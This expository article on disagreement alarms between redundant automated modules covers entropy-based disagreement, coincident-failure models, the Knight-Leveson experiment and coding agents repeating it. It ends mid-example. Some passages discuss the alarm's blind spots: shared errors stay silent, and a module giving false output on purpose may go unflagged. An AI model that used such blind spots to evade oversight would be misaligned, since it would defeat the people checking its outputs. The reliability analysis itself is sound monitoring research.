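# Disagreement between redundant automated modules as a warning of unfamiliar situations

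## How does an alarm based on disagreement work?

A disagreement alarm is a safeguard for automated decisions. Several automated modules assess the same case separately, and a simple rule compares their outputs. The system acts on the outputs if they roughly match and sends the case to a person if they differ by more than a set threshold. Engineers have used versions of this idea in rocket computers, aircraft controls and web servers, and machine-learning researchers have since applied it to trained models.

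An air-defence station might use three modules to judge whether each radar track (the record of one object's positions over time) is a threat. A physics model fits a trajectory to the positions and infers what sort of craft could fly it. A classifier, trained on several years of tracks that officers had labelled, compares the new track with the patterns in those. A rule set, which officers wrote by hand, checks whether the object answers an identification signal, follows a filed flight plan, and is heading for a protected site.

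At 9:10 an airliner crosses the coast. All three modules receive the same radar data, but not each other's output. They estimate the probability of a threat at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. These estimates barely differ, so the system logs the track as harmless and nobody looks at it.

At 9:40 a large research balloon drifts in on an unusual wind. The physics model returns 0.10 because no dangerous object in the model flies so slowly. The classifier, which had no balloons in its training data, returns 0.80. The rule set returns 0.60 because the balloon has no identification or flight plan. The spread between these scores is over the threshold, so the system abstains, meaning it gives no answer, and sends the track and all three scores to an officer.

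The balloon is an unfamiliar input, a case unlike those the modules were designed, tested or trained for. Machine-learning papers call such a case out-of-distribution. In *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024) include both data just outside what a model normally handles and data that look nothing like it.

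### Measuring the disagreement

The right measure of disagreement depends on the kind of output. If the station turns each score into a label, with a cut-off at 0.5, the balloon gets one "no threat" label and two "threat" labels. The simplest rule sounds the alarm whenever any two labels differ. *Arguing Machines* (2017) used this rule to select images for human review, comparing the top answers of two classifiers. With more than two modules, one can also measure the share of modules outside the majority (here one in three) or the share of pairs that differ (here two in three). But labels hide how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels although the modules practically agree, while 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label.

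Disagreement between numerical outputs is usually measured by their range or standard deviation. Suppose the modules also estimate how many minutes the balloon needs to reach a nearby town, and return 9, 10 and 23. The range is 14 minutes and the standard deviation is about 6.4, and the designer has to decide how much of that is ordinary imprecision. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a rule of this type in Airbus flight controls. One computer monitors a differently built partner, and the pair shuts down if their disagreement exceeds a set limit. Another pair then takes over.

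Probabilities allow something finer. A common measure takes the uncertainty of the averaged forecast and subtracts the average uncertainty of the separate forecasts. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

so that a forecast of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain forecast has none. The balloon's three scores average 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Taken separately they have entropies of 0.47, 0.72 and 0.97, which average 0.72. The disagreement is the remainder, 0.28 bits.

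If all three modules had returned 0.5, the average forecast would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. A disagreement alarm therefore misses cases where all the modules are equally unsure, and a station needs a second alarm for low confidence if a person is to see those cases.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

A low threshold sends the officer too many tracks, while a high one misses mistakes. Precision and recall measure this tradeoff. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true problems, and recall is the share of true problems that the alarm flags.

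Na and Kim (2026), in *ReviewMap*, supply real counts small enough to follow by hand. They had three language models, from Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA, sort 470 comments from scientific peer reviews by whether each comment checked a paper's claims or judged its value, with a fallback label for comments that fitted neither. Five people sorted the same comments. The models' joint label differed from the people's most common label on 47 comments. If a split vote among the models counts as the alarm, the results look like this:

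| | Differs from the human label | Matches it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models split (flagged) | 30 | 39 | 69 |
| Models unanimous (not flagged) | 17 | 384 | 401 |
| Total | 47 | 423 | 470 |

Precision is 30 out of 69, or 43%. Recall is 30 out of 47, or 64%. Someone who checked 69 comments at random would expect to find about seven of the mismatches, so the alarm is worth a good deal. But the other 17 are silent errors, cases on which the modules agree on a wrong output, and no threshold would have brought them up, since these votes had no split to detect. (The human label is itself a soft target. All five people agreed on only 352 of the comments, and Na and Kim decline to treat their majority as error-free.)

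The 69 flagged comments are also about 15% of the total, so checking them all requires a review budget, the share of cases that people have time to check, of at least that size. A station whose officers can check only 5% of its tracks has to raise its threshold until the alarm flags no more than 5%, and accept lower recall.

Designers often choose the threshold by trying several values on cases whose answers they know. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, measures how similar five written chains of reasoning about the same post are and uses that similarity to decide which posts to send for review. The researchers tried cut-offs between 0.60 and 0.85 on 200 calibration posts and kept 0.72, which gave the best F1 score, a combination of precision and recall. They then used 1,000 new posts for the test. They wanted to find posts on which human annotators disagree,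 and a cut-off that works for that may not work for finding posts that the models get wrong.

Every precision or recall figure applies to only one definition of a problem. Suppose the modules disagree about an ordinary airliner whose identification equipment has failed, and the majority answer is wrong. The flag is correct for an alarm meant to catch errors, but it is a false alarm for one meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. If every module judges a strange track correctly, no flag is raised, which counts as a miss only for the alarm meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. An alarm for deception is meant to catch a module that gives a false output on purpose, which can happen even in a routine case.

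### Voting hides what an alarm reports

Many systems with several modules automatically choose one answer by vote and never show anyone that the modules disagreed. If the station had used a vote to classify the balloon, the result would have been "threat", two to one, and no one would have seen the physics model's answer, which was correct.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, recommend voting for self-driving cars and give an example that cuts both ways. Four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag. The fifth identifies a person and votes to brake. The car drives on. In their telling the fifth module is mistaken, but the votes would fall the same way if there were a person on the road and the other four were mistaken.

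Voting originated in hardware, where *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed a scheme it credits to John von Neumann. Three identical copies of a circuit feed a voting circuit, which passes on the majority output. If each copy survives a mission with probability *R*, and the copies fail independently, at least two of the three survive with probability 3*R*² − 2*R*³. This is 0.993 when *R* = 0.95, but when *R* is below 0.5, three copies are less reliable than one.

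The computer that steered the Saturn V rocket used this scheme, and its designers added a second circuit that they called a disagreement detector. NASA's *Redundancy*, a text on spaceborne computers, explains that the voter disregards an odd output and the rocket flies on, while the detector signals the ground equipment that the voter's three inputs were not identical. This signal is very important before launch, because if one copy is already broken and the voter masks it, the system works only as long as both remaining copies do. At *R* = 0.95 for each copy, the probability of that is about 0.90, which is lower than the 0.95 for a single computer. The Saturn's engineers therefore thought it dangerous to use a voter without an alarm.

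One can measure how much a vote conceals. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested sets of object detectors in a driving simulator and compared three voting rules: accept an object if any detector finds it, if at least half do, or if all do. Because accuracy after the vote depends on the rule, they assessed the modules before any vote, using two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases in which at least one module is right, and certainty is the share in which all of them are. The accuracy of every voting rule falls between the two.

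For a yes-or-no judgement, these quantities also determine how often the alarm sounds. Suppose the station's three modules are all right on 900 of 1,000 tracks, and at least one is right on 980. Then they disagree on 80 tracks, and the simplest alarm sounds on all of those. A good voting rule might get most of the 80 right without alerting anyone. On the remaining 20 tracks, all three modules give the same wrong answer, so neither voting nor an alarm can help.

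Bishop reports a similar effect in software testing. When testers re-examined three reactor-protection programs and investigated every discrepancy, they found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority vote exposed it, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The experiments also used different programs, so Bishop offers the voting rule as only part of the explanation. If two programs share a fault and outvote the correct one, a tester who trusts the vote will miss the fault.

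Not every disagreement means that a program is faulty. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when a system outvotes one of its programs, the cause may be a design fault, a temporary hardware glitch, or two correct programs that differ. In railway signalling, for example, when two trains need the same stretch of track, stopping either one is equally safe, so two correct programs can choose different trains to stop.

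### Copies and diverse modules

The Saturn's three copies were identical. Identical copies protect against random hardware faults, such as a worn part or a broken connection, because such a fault rarely strikes two copies in the same place at once, but they don't protect against design faults. If the station ran its classifier on three computers, all three would agree and give the balloon 0.80. Littlewood and colleagues make the general point that copying a component also copies its design faults, so all the copies fail together whenever a case triggers one.

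The intended remedy is diverse redundancy, which means running several modules that do the same job but were built differently. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed it for software in 1977 and 1978 under the name N-version programming. Several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, and a voter compares the results. Baudry and Monperrus (2014) recount in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* the hope that different people using different languages and methods would introduce different faults. Designers can go further and give the modules different inputs and physical principles, as when an aircraft carries several kinds of instrument to estimate its speed. The radar station does a little of this, with equations in one module, examples in another and written rules in the third.

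Most early work used diverse versions of a system to outvote faults, but later projects used disagreement between the versions as an alarm. One example in Baudry and Monperrus's survey is a 2006 intrusion detector that ran three different web servers on three operating systems and compared their answers. An ordinary request should get equivalent answers from all three servers, while an attack aimed at a weakness in one of them should not. The detector raised few false alarms when tested on a month of a campus site's traffic, about 800,000 requests.

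### From scatter to novelty

Disagreement should reveal that a case is new because the modules have been corrected only on familiar cases. Whoever built or trained them checked their outputs on airliners and corrected them until they were right, so the modules should agree on airliners. On an unfamiliar case, such as a balloon, each module's output depends on how it happens to be built. Since the modules are built differently, their outputs should differ.

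A simple version comes from machine learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a way for a learning program to select the most informative examples. The program trains a committee of learners on the same data, then chooses an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative.

Their simplest illustration is a guessing game. A teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and tells learners whether a given number is too high or too low. Suppose 0.3 was too low and 0.5 too high. Any number between those two fits the data, so four learners might guess 0.33, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.47. If they are asked about 0.40, they split two against two, because the data leave the answer open. The teacher's answer then rules out roughly half of the remaining possibilities, and with a very large committee of learners the information gained approaches one bit per question.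 Random questions do far worse, because more and more of them fall where the learners already know the answer.

But the same four learners all answer "too high" when asked about 0.9, although 0.9 is much further than 0.40 is from any number the teacher has ruled on. They agree because they all assume that there is a single dividing line. That assumption is correct in the game, since Seung and colleagues assume that the true rule is among those the learners can represent. If the teacher's answer instead flipped back to "too low" above 0.8, all four learners would be wrong about 0.9 and would still agree. So even in the most favorable setting, disagreement depends on what the data and the learners' shared assumptions together leave undecided, and an unfamiliar case doesn't always produce it. Learners can also disagree about familiar cases that are close calls.

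Inferring from the modules' disagreement that a situation is unfamiliar therefore requires two assumptions. One is that the modules differ in ways that matter for the new case. Two classifiers written in different programming languages but trained on the same tracks may treat a balloon identically. All three of the station's modules read the same radar, so if the receiver reports an object that isn't there, their differences in reasoning don't protect against the error.

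The other assumption is that the modules do not make the same mistake. Separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases, as reliability theorists explained in the 1980s, and trained models have a common source of error in their data. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), which used two language models to build a queue of disagreements for human checking, warns that overlapping training data can make agreement overstate reliability. At the radar station, the common source might be a handbook. If the officers who labelled the tracks, the officers who wrote the rules and the engineers who listed dangerous craft for the physics model all learned from it that nothing slow is a threat, a slow armed drone will get three similarly low scores, so no one will check it.

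## Why do separately built modules fail on the same cases?

Suppose two modules each fail on one case in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million cases, and this calculation accounts for much of the appeal of redundancy. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) apply the same calculation to a safety system with three modules that works as long as any one of them does. Engineers would only have to show that each module fails at most once in 100 demands, which is fairly cheap. They could then claim one failure in a million demands for the whole system, which would cost far more to show directly.

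The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that one module's failure gives no information about the other's. Over a million cases, the first module fails on about 1,000. For both modules to fail on only one case in a million, the second must fail on just one of those 1,000, the same rate as on other cases. But the first module failed on all of those cases, so they are probably harder than average. If the second module fails on 300 of them, joint failures are 300 times as common as the calculation implies.

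The assumption that redundant modules fail independently is easier to defend when the failures come from parts that wear out or break. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, find it reasonable for physical faults if the redundant components have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation, and enough shielding from their surroundings. Programming errors come from human reasoning, so two programmers can make the same mistake even if they work in separate buildings.

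### How varying difficulty creates dependence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a program for the same specification. For any case *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Littlewood and colleagues call this the difficulty of the case. The same idea applies to a trained classifier if the population is all the classifiers that the same kind of training could have produced.

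Now pick two modules from the population at random, which is the model's version of two teams working in isolation. On a fixed case *x* each fails with probability θ(*x*), and because the picks are separate, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In service the cases vary, so one has to average these probabilities over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs. A single module then fails with probability E[θ], where E stands for the average, and two modules fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between cases, equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

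P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both modules would fail if their failures were independent. Since a variance can't be negative, such pairs can't on average fail together less often than that, and they match it only if every case is equally difficult. For example, a balloon at the radar station would have to be as hard to judge as a scheduled airliner.

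Modules can fail independently on each case and yet not overall. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. The coins don't influence each other, but they share the condition, so one coin's result is weak evidence of what the condition was.

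The gap is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90% of the station's tracks are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. A single module fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 of all tracks. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.059², or about 0.0035. The model gives 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025, about seven times as high, because 85% of a module's failures happen on hard tracks, where a second module fails half the time. Once one module has failed, the chance that the other fails too rises from 6% to 43%.

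Modules that almost never fail on ordinary cases can still fail together on rare ones, so a low failure rate is no evidence of independence. Littlewood and colleagues work through a small example with four possible programs and five possible demands, in which every program handles the demand that makes up 99% of the traffic. The average program fails on only 0.58% of demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of demands, but the actual figure is 0.37%, over 100 times higher, because all the failures fall within the remaining 1%.

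This dependence removes much of the benefit of adding modules to a voting system. Eckhardt and Lee had no field data on how difficulty varies, so they tried a distribution they thought plausible, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A designer who assumed independence would use five programs to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under the model it takes 17. On any case where more than half of the population of programs fails, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

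These are averages over many pairs of programs that teams might have written. A particular pair may have faults that never overlap, so the two programs never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting heads twice in a row, which doesn't show that a coin is biased. The formula can't be used to tell whether a given station's pair is better or worse than average.

### Can deliberate differences beat independence?

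Eckhardt and Lee draw both modules from one population, so the same cases are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to modules that come from different development methods, for example different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

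P(both fail) = E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B too. If those cases tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independent modules would.

Suppose that module A fails half the time on slow objects, which make up a tenth of the tracks, and module B fails half the time on a different tenth, fast objects without a flight plan. Each fails 1% of the time on everything else. Each module's overall failure rate is still 0.059, but they fail together on only 0.0011 of tracks. That is less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent, and about a twentieth of the rate when the same tracks were hard for both.

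Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they expect any two methods to differ somewhat in which cases they make difficult. If two methods produce equally reliable modules, a pair with one module from each should on average fail together less often than a pair from a single method. If the second method is much worse, the mixed pair can fail together more often than two modules from the better method, even when the methods are very different. With three modules and a majority vote, mixing methods can make the result worse even when the methods are equally reliable, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the mix.

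Using different sensors and principles of operation doesn't guarantee that modules will fail on different cases either. An aircraft that measures its speed in two physically different ways has some protection against a blocked tube or a broken wire. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that this protection doesn't extend to design faults in the programs that process the measurements, because the people who wrote those programs may have struggled with the same situations. The radar station's physics model and rule set are very different, but it is still necessary to check whether the same tracks are hard for both.

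### What difficulty does to the alarm

Eckhardt and Lee wrote about voting, but their model also applies to a disagreement alarm. The results below follow from the model and don't appear in their paper.

Suppose a case has difficulty θ, meaning that each of two modules with yes-or-no outputs fails on it independently with probability θ. The modules disagree when exactly one of them fails, which has probability 2θ(1 − θ). This probability is zero at θ = 0, rises to one half at θ = 0.5, and falls back to zero as θ approaches 1. At θ = 0.95, exactly one module fails in only 9.5% of cases, while both fail in about 90%. When both fail on a yes-or-no question, they give the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to warn of the error.

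The table applies this to 1,000 of the station's tracks, 900 easy and 100 hard. The last column shows the same hard tracks with their difficulty raised from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Expected number of tracks | 900 easy tracks, θ = 0.01 | 100 hard tracks, θ = 0.5 | 100 hard tracks, θ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modules right | 882 | 25 | 0.25 |
| One wrong (alarm sounds) | 18 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Both wrong (silent error) | 0.1 | 25 | 90 |

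With θ = 0.5 on the hard tracks, the station gets about 68 alarms and 25 silent errors. When the hard tracks become harder, it gets 27 alarms and 90 silent errors. Someone who watched only the number of alarms would conclude that the modules were doing better.

The model also gives the alarm's recall for one module's errors. When that module is wrong, the alarm sounds only if the other module is right, and the probability of that is 1 − θ. In the original example, where θ is 0.01 or 0.5, each module makes 59 errors in 1,000 tracks, and the other module is right on about 34 of those. The alarm therefore catches 57% of the module's errors, whereas a designer who assumed independence would have expected 94%.

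Extra modules help far more when θ is near 0.5 than when it is near 1. The alarm misses a wrong answer only if every module is wrong. At θ = 0.5, this happens in 25% of cases with two modules, 12.5% with three, and 0.1% with ten. At θ = 0.95, all ten modules are still wrong in 60% of cases.

θ rises well above one half only when something pushes most modules toward the same wrong answer, such as misleading evidence or a false belief that their builders shared. The slow armed drone is a case of this kind. Obscurity alone shouldn't raise θ that far, because a module that has nothing to go on and guesses between two answers is right half the time, which is when disagreement is most frequent. The alarm is therefore good at finding ambiguous cases and poor at finding deceptive-looking ones. θ also doesn't measure unfamiliarity, since a strange object may be easy for every module.

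Two modules are somewhat more likely to reveal a shared failure when their outputs can take more than two values, because both can be wrong and still differ. If a balloon is 40 minutes from a town and the modules return 9 and 23, both are badly wrong, but they differ enough to trigger the alarm. Outputs of 9 and 10 would not trigger it. Eckhardt and Lee count both situations as coincident errors because they assume that nobody could step in fast enough in a critical system such as flight control, so a detected failure is still a failure. The distinction matters at a radar station where an officer has time to look, because only the larger disagreement would prompt a check.

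### Common causes

The explanation so far assumes that the teams work in complete isolation, which Salako and Strigini consider unlikely in practice. Developers often have similar schooling and use the same reference books. The project manager sends every team the same corrections to the specification, and may have all the modules tested on the same cases. Similar schooling fits into the original model, since it makes some cases difficult for everybody. An event that may or may not happen during development, such as a misleading correction, also makes the modules' failures dependent on each other even for a single fixed case.

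Suppose the specification is vague about objects that hover, and there is a 50% chance that the manager issues a wrong clarification. If the manager does, each team's module fails on hovering objects with probability 0.9; otherwise, it fails with probability 0.1. Each module's overall chance of failure is therefore 0.5. If the teams were isolated, both modules would fail 25% of the time, and they would disagree 50% of the time. Because both teams receive the same message, both modules fail 41% of the time, and they disagree only 18% of the time.

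One response is to cut off contact between the teams, but this has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Both companies used different kinds of processor. Salako and Strigini describe a tradeoff in which correcting the specification may make each module more reliable but also make the remaining failures more likely to coincide, so the system as a whole can become more or less reliable.

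Testing involves a similar tradeoff. In back-to-back testing, engineers run the modules on the same cases and investigate every disagreement. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, note that this makes the individual modules more reliable but reduces the diversity between them. In the station's example, each module makes 59 errors per 1,000 tracks, and the two share 25 of them. In the extreme case where engineers find and fix every fault that causes a disagreement, each module's errors fall from 59 to 25. The remaining errors are all silent, so the alarm catches none of them. Silent errors are no more common than before, but the alarm will probably become less useful if the station keeps repairing its modules this way.

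Data and equipment, such as the station's labelled tracks and its single radar, can also be common causes of failure, as can the comparator, the component that checks whether the outputs match. Eckhardt and Lee assume a perfect voter, and Littlewood and colleagues make much the same assumption for most of their results. A real comparator with a threshold entered in the wrong units could suppress every alarm, however diverse the modules are.

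Engineers call a failure of several components through one shared source a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on these failures and date the first guideline to 1975. Engineers usually begin by looking for components that might fail together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. For automated modules, the shared factors to look for would include the specification, the training data, the sensors and the people who checked the outputs.

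The beta-factor method then puts a number on the shared failures. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it attributes a fraction β of a component's failure rate to common causes, such as vibration, miscalibration or poor maintenance, and the rest to random faults of its own. If each of two components fails with probability *q*, and a common cause always disables both, then approximately

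P(both fail) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

For the two modules from the start of the section, with *q* = 0.001, if β is 10%, common causes contribute 0.0001 to the probability that both fail, and coinciding separate faults contribute 0.0000008. The pair therefore fails in about one in 10,000 cases, 100 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. A third component of the same kind would further shrink the contribution from coincidence but leave the 0.0001 unchanged, so extra copies can't reduce the failure rate below the level set by β.

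The method was designed for hardware. Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*, a summary of one part of an international safety standard, lists a procedure for estimating common-cause failures and limits it to hardware-related ones. One can still express the station's example in these terms, which gives a β of about 40%. But that single figure doesn't show that nearly all the joint failures are on hard tracks, so it would be wrong for any other mix of easy and hard tracks. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for this reason that one correlation coefficient could describe software adequately.

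### The limits of testing

If testers can't assume that the modules fail independently, they can run them together and count the joint failures. This is practical only for modest targets. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has only a 1% chance of getting through about 4,600 cases without a failure. So, as Littlewood and colleagues explain, testers who see no failures in that many cases can be 99% confident that the failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000. To be equally confident of a rate of one in 10,000, they need 46,000 cases. To confirm the original claim of one joint failure in a million, they would need 4.6 million, which is more than 12 years of work for a station that handles 1,000 tracks a day.

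Aviation has far stricter targets, which make direct testing impractical. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years. Such a strict target is reasonable. Under a similar requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

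When a system's reliability is calculated by assuming that its modules fail independently, almost all of the apparent reliability can come from that assumption rather than from tests. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail once in a million executions, in a system that fails if two or more of them fail at once. Under independence, the system fails about three times in a trillion executions. If it runs once a second, its probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. No one could have reached that figure by testing the whole system. Without the assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

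Testers also can't first establish that programs fail independently and then rely on it. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times as often. A 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would naturally take this as support for independence. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson's did in the 1980s, but can't confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

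Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for *t* hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for at least another *t* hours without a failure is only 50%. A 50% chance of running for a billion hours without a failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours beforehand. Evidence from past projects can strengthen the case, but usually by much less than these targets require, because a team that achieved low dependence between programs several times before may not do so again. Measuring the dependence between two particular programs has the same limit as measuring their joint failures, because it requires observing those failures.

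Computers have since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has eased the purely statistical problem. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. But as tests get longer, more depends on whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the test oracle, the source of the correct answers, is right.

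The oracle, the source of correct answers for a test, is a particular concern for a disagreement alarm, even at modest targets. Testers can't find silent errors by checking only the cases where the modules differ, so they need an independent correct answer for every case, including the thousands on which the modules agree. If the station gets those answers from officers who learned from the same handbook as the builders, the officers will also label a slow armed drone harmless, and the test will mark all three modules correct.

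## How often do separately written programs share failures?

When some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Researchers can't work out the size of this effect from theory alone, so they have had many people, and more recently many AI models, write the same program separately. They then run all the programs on the same inputs and count the shared failures.

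### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes the best-known experiment, which used a problem much like the radar station's. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes and tests them against fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

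The students all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They wrote in Pascal, sent their questions by e-mail and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. The cases were different for each program because a common set would have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

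Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per case, including the launch decision. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of the 241 results differed from the gold program's. The programs were good even by this strict standard, as six never failed and the average program failed about 700 of the million cases.

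To test for independence, let *p*ᵢ be the measured failure rate of program *i*. If the programs failed independently, the probabilities that none of them fails on a case, and that exactly one does, would be

P₀ = ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ · Σ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ),

and the probability that two or more fail would be 1 − P₀ − P₁. A calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post, puts the expected number of such cases at 127 in the million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed together. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, while 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

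Some shared failures came from a simple misunderstanding of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but two programs failed together because of it only eight times, so a shared fault doesn't always produce many shared failures.

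The same counts show that redundancy still helped. Two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 cases in a million, which is about 36 times the rate expected if failures were independent but far below the 700 for a single program. When one program was wrong, the other was right about 98% of the time, and in those cases an alarm that compared all 241 results would have sounded.

### The dispute over the method

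Four proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment for years: Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson replied to the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They called the programming casual and thought 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published method, and that their programs were more reliable than any of his group's for which failure rates were available. In one experiment at UCLA, Avizienis's university, the average program failed on 27% of its test cases, though those cases may have been deliberately difficult.

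The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, which had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. But two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated, so counting identical faults is a poor way to estimate how often programs fail together. According to Knight and Leveson, the study did not test independence or publish failure rates. They also said that its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

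Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure, which counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Like Eckhardt and Lee's definition, theirs suits an interceptor, which has to act at once, better than an alarm that a person can follow up.

Later experiments gave some support to each side. NASA sponsored one at four universities, with 20 programs and more than 900,000 test cases. The researchers, who included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same aircraft instrument from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk found in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that only four of the 34 programs failed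 in 100,000 random cases. Two programs failed together on just 57 cases, all involving the same badly written program, and no case made three programs fail.

Cai and colleagues credit the stable specification, better training and a cleaner procedure. This supports the critics' claim that the process matters, although the two experiments also differed in programming language, team size and students, so it's hard to say which change made the difference. Their estimate that a three-program system is 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single program is probably too high. They divide the 57 shared failures by the 5,984 possible triples, but each failing pair belongs to 32 triples. When all of those are counted, a majority vote is still about 450 times as reliable.

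### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which write and test software on their own. They combined five agent products with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all. Of these, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

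On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 cases, which is 29 standard deviations above the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs as programs written in other languages by other companies' agents.

Most of the failing programs made the same mistake about circles. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 8, a faulty program reports that the points don't fit.

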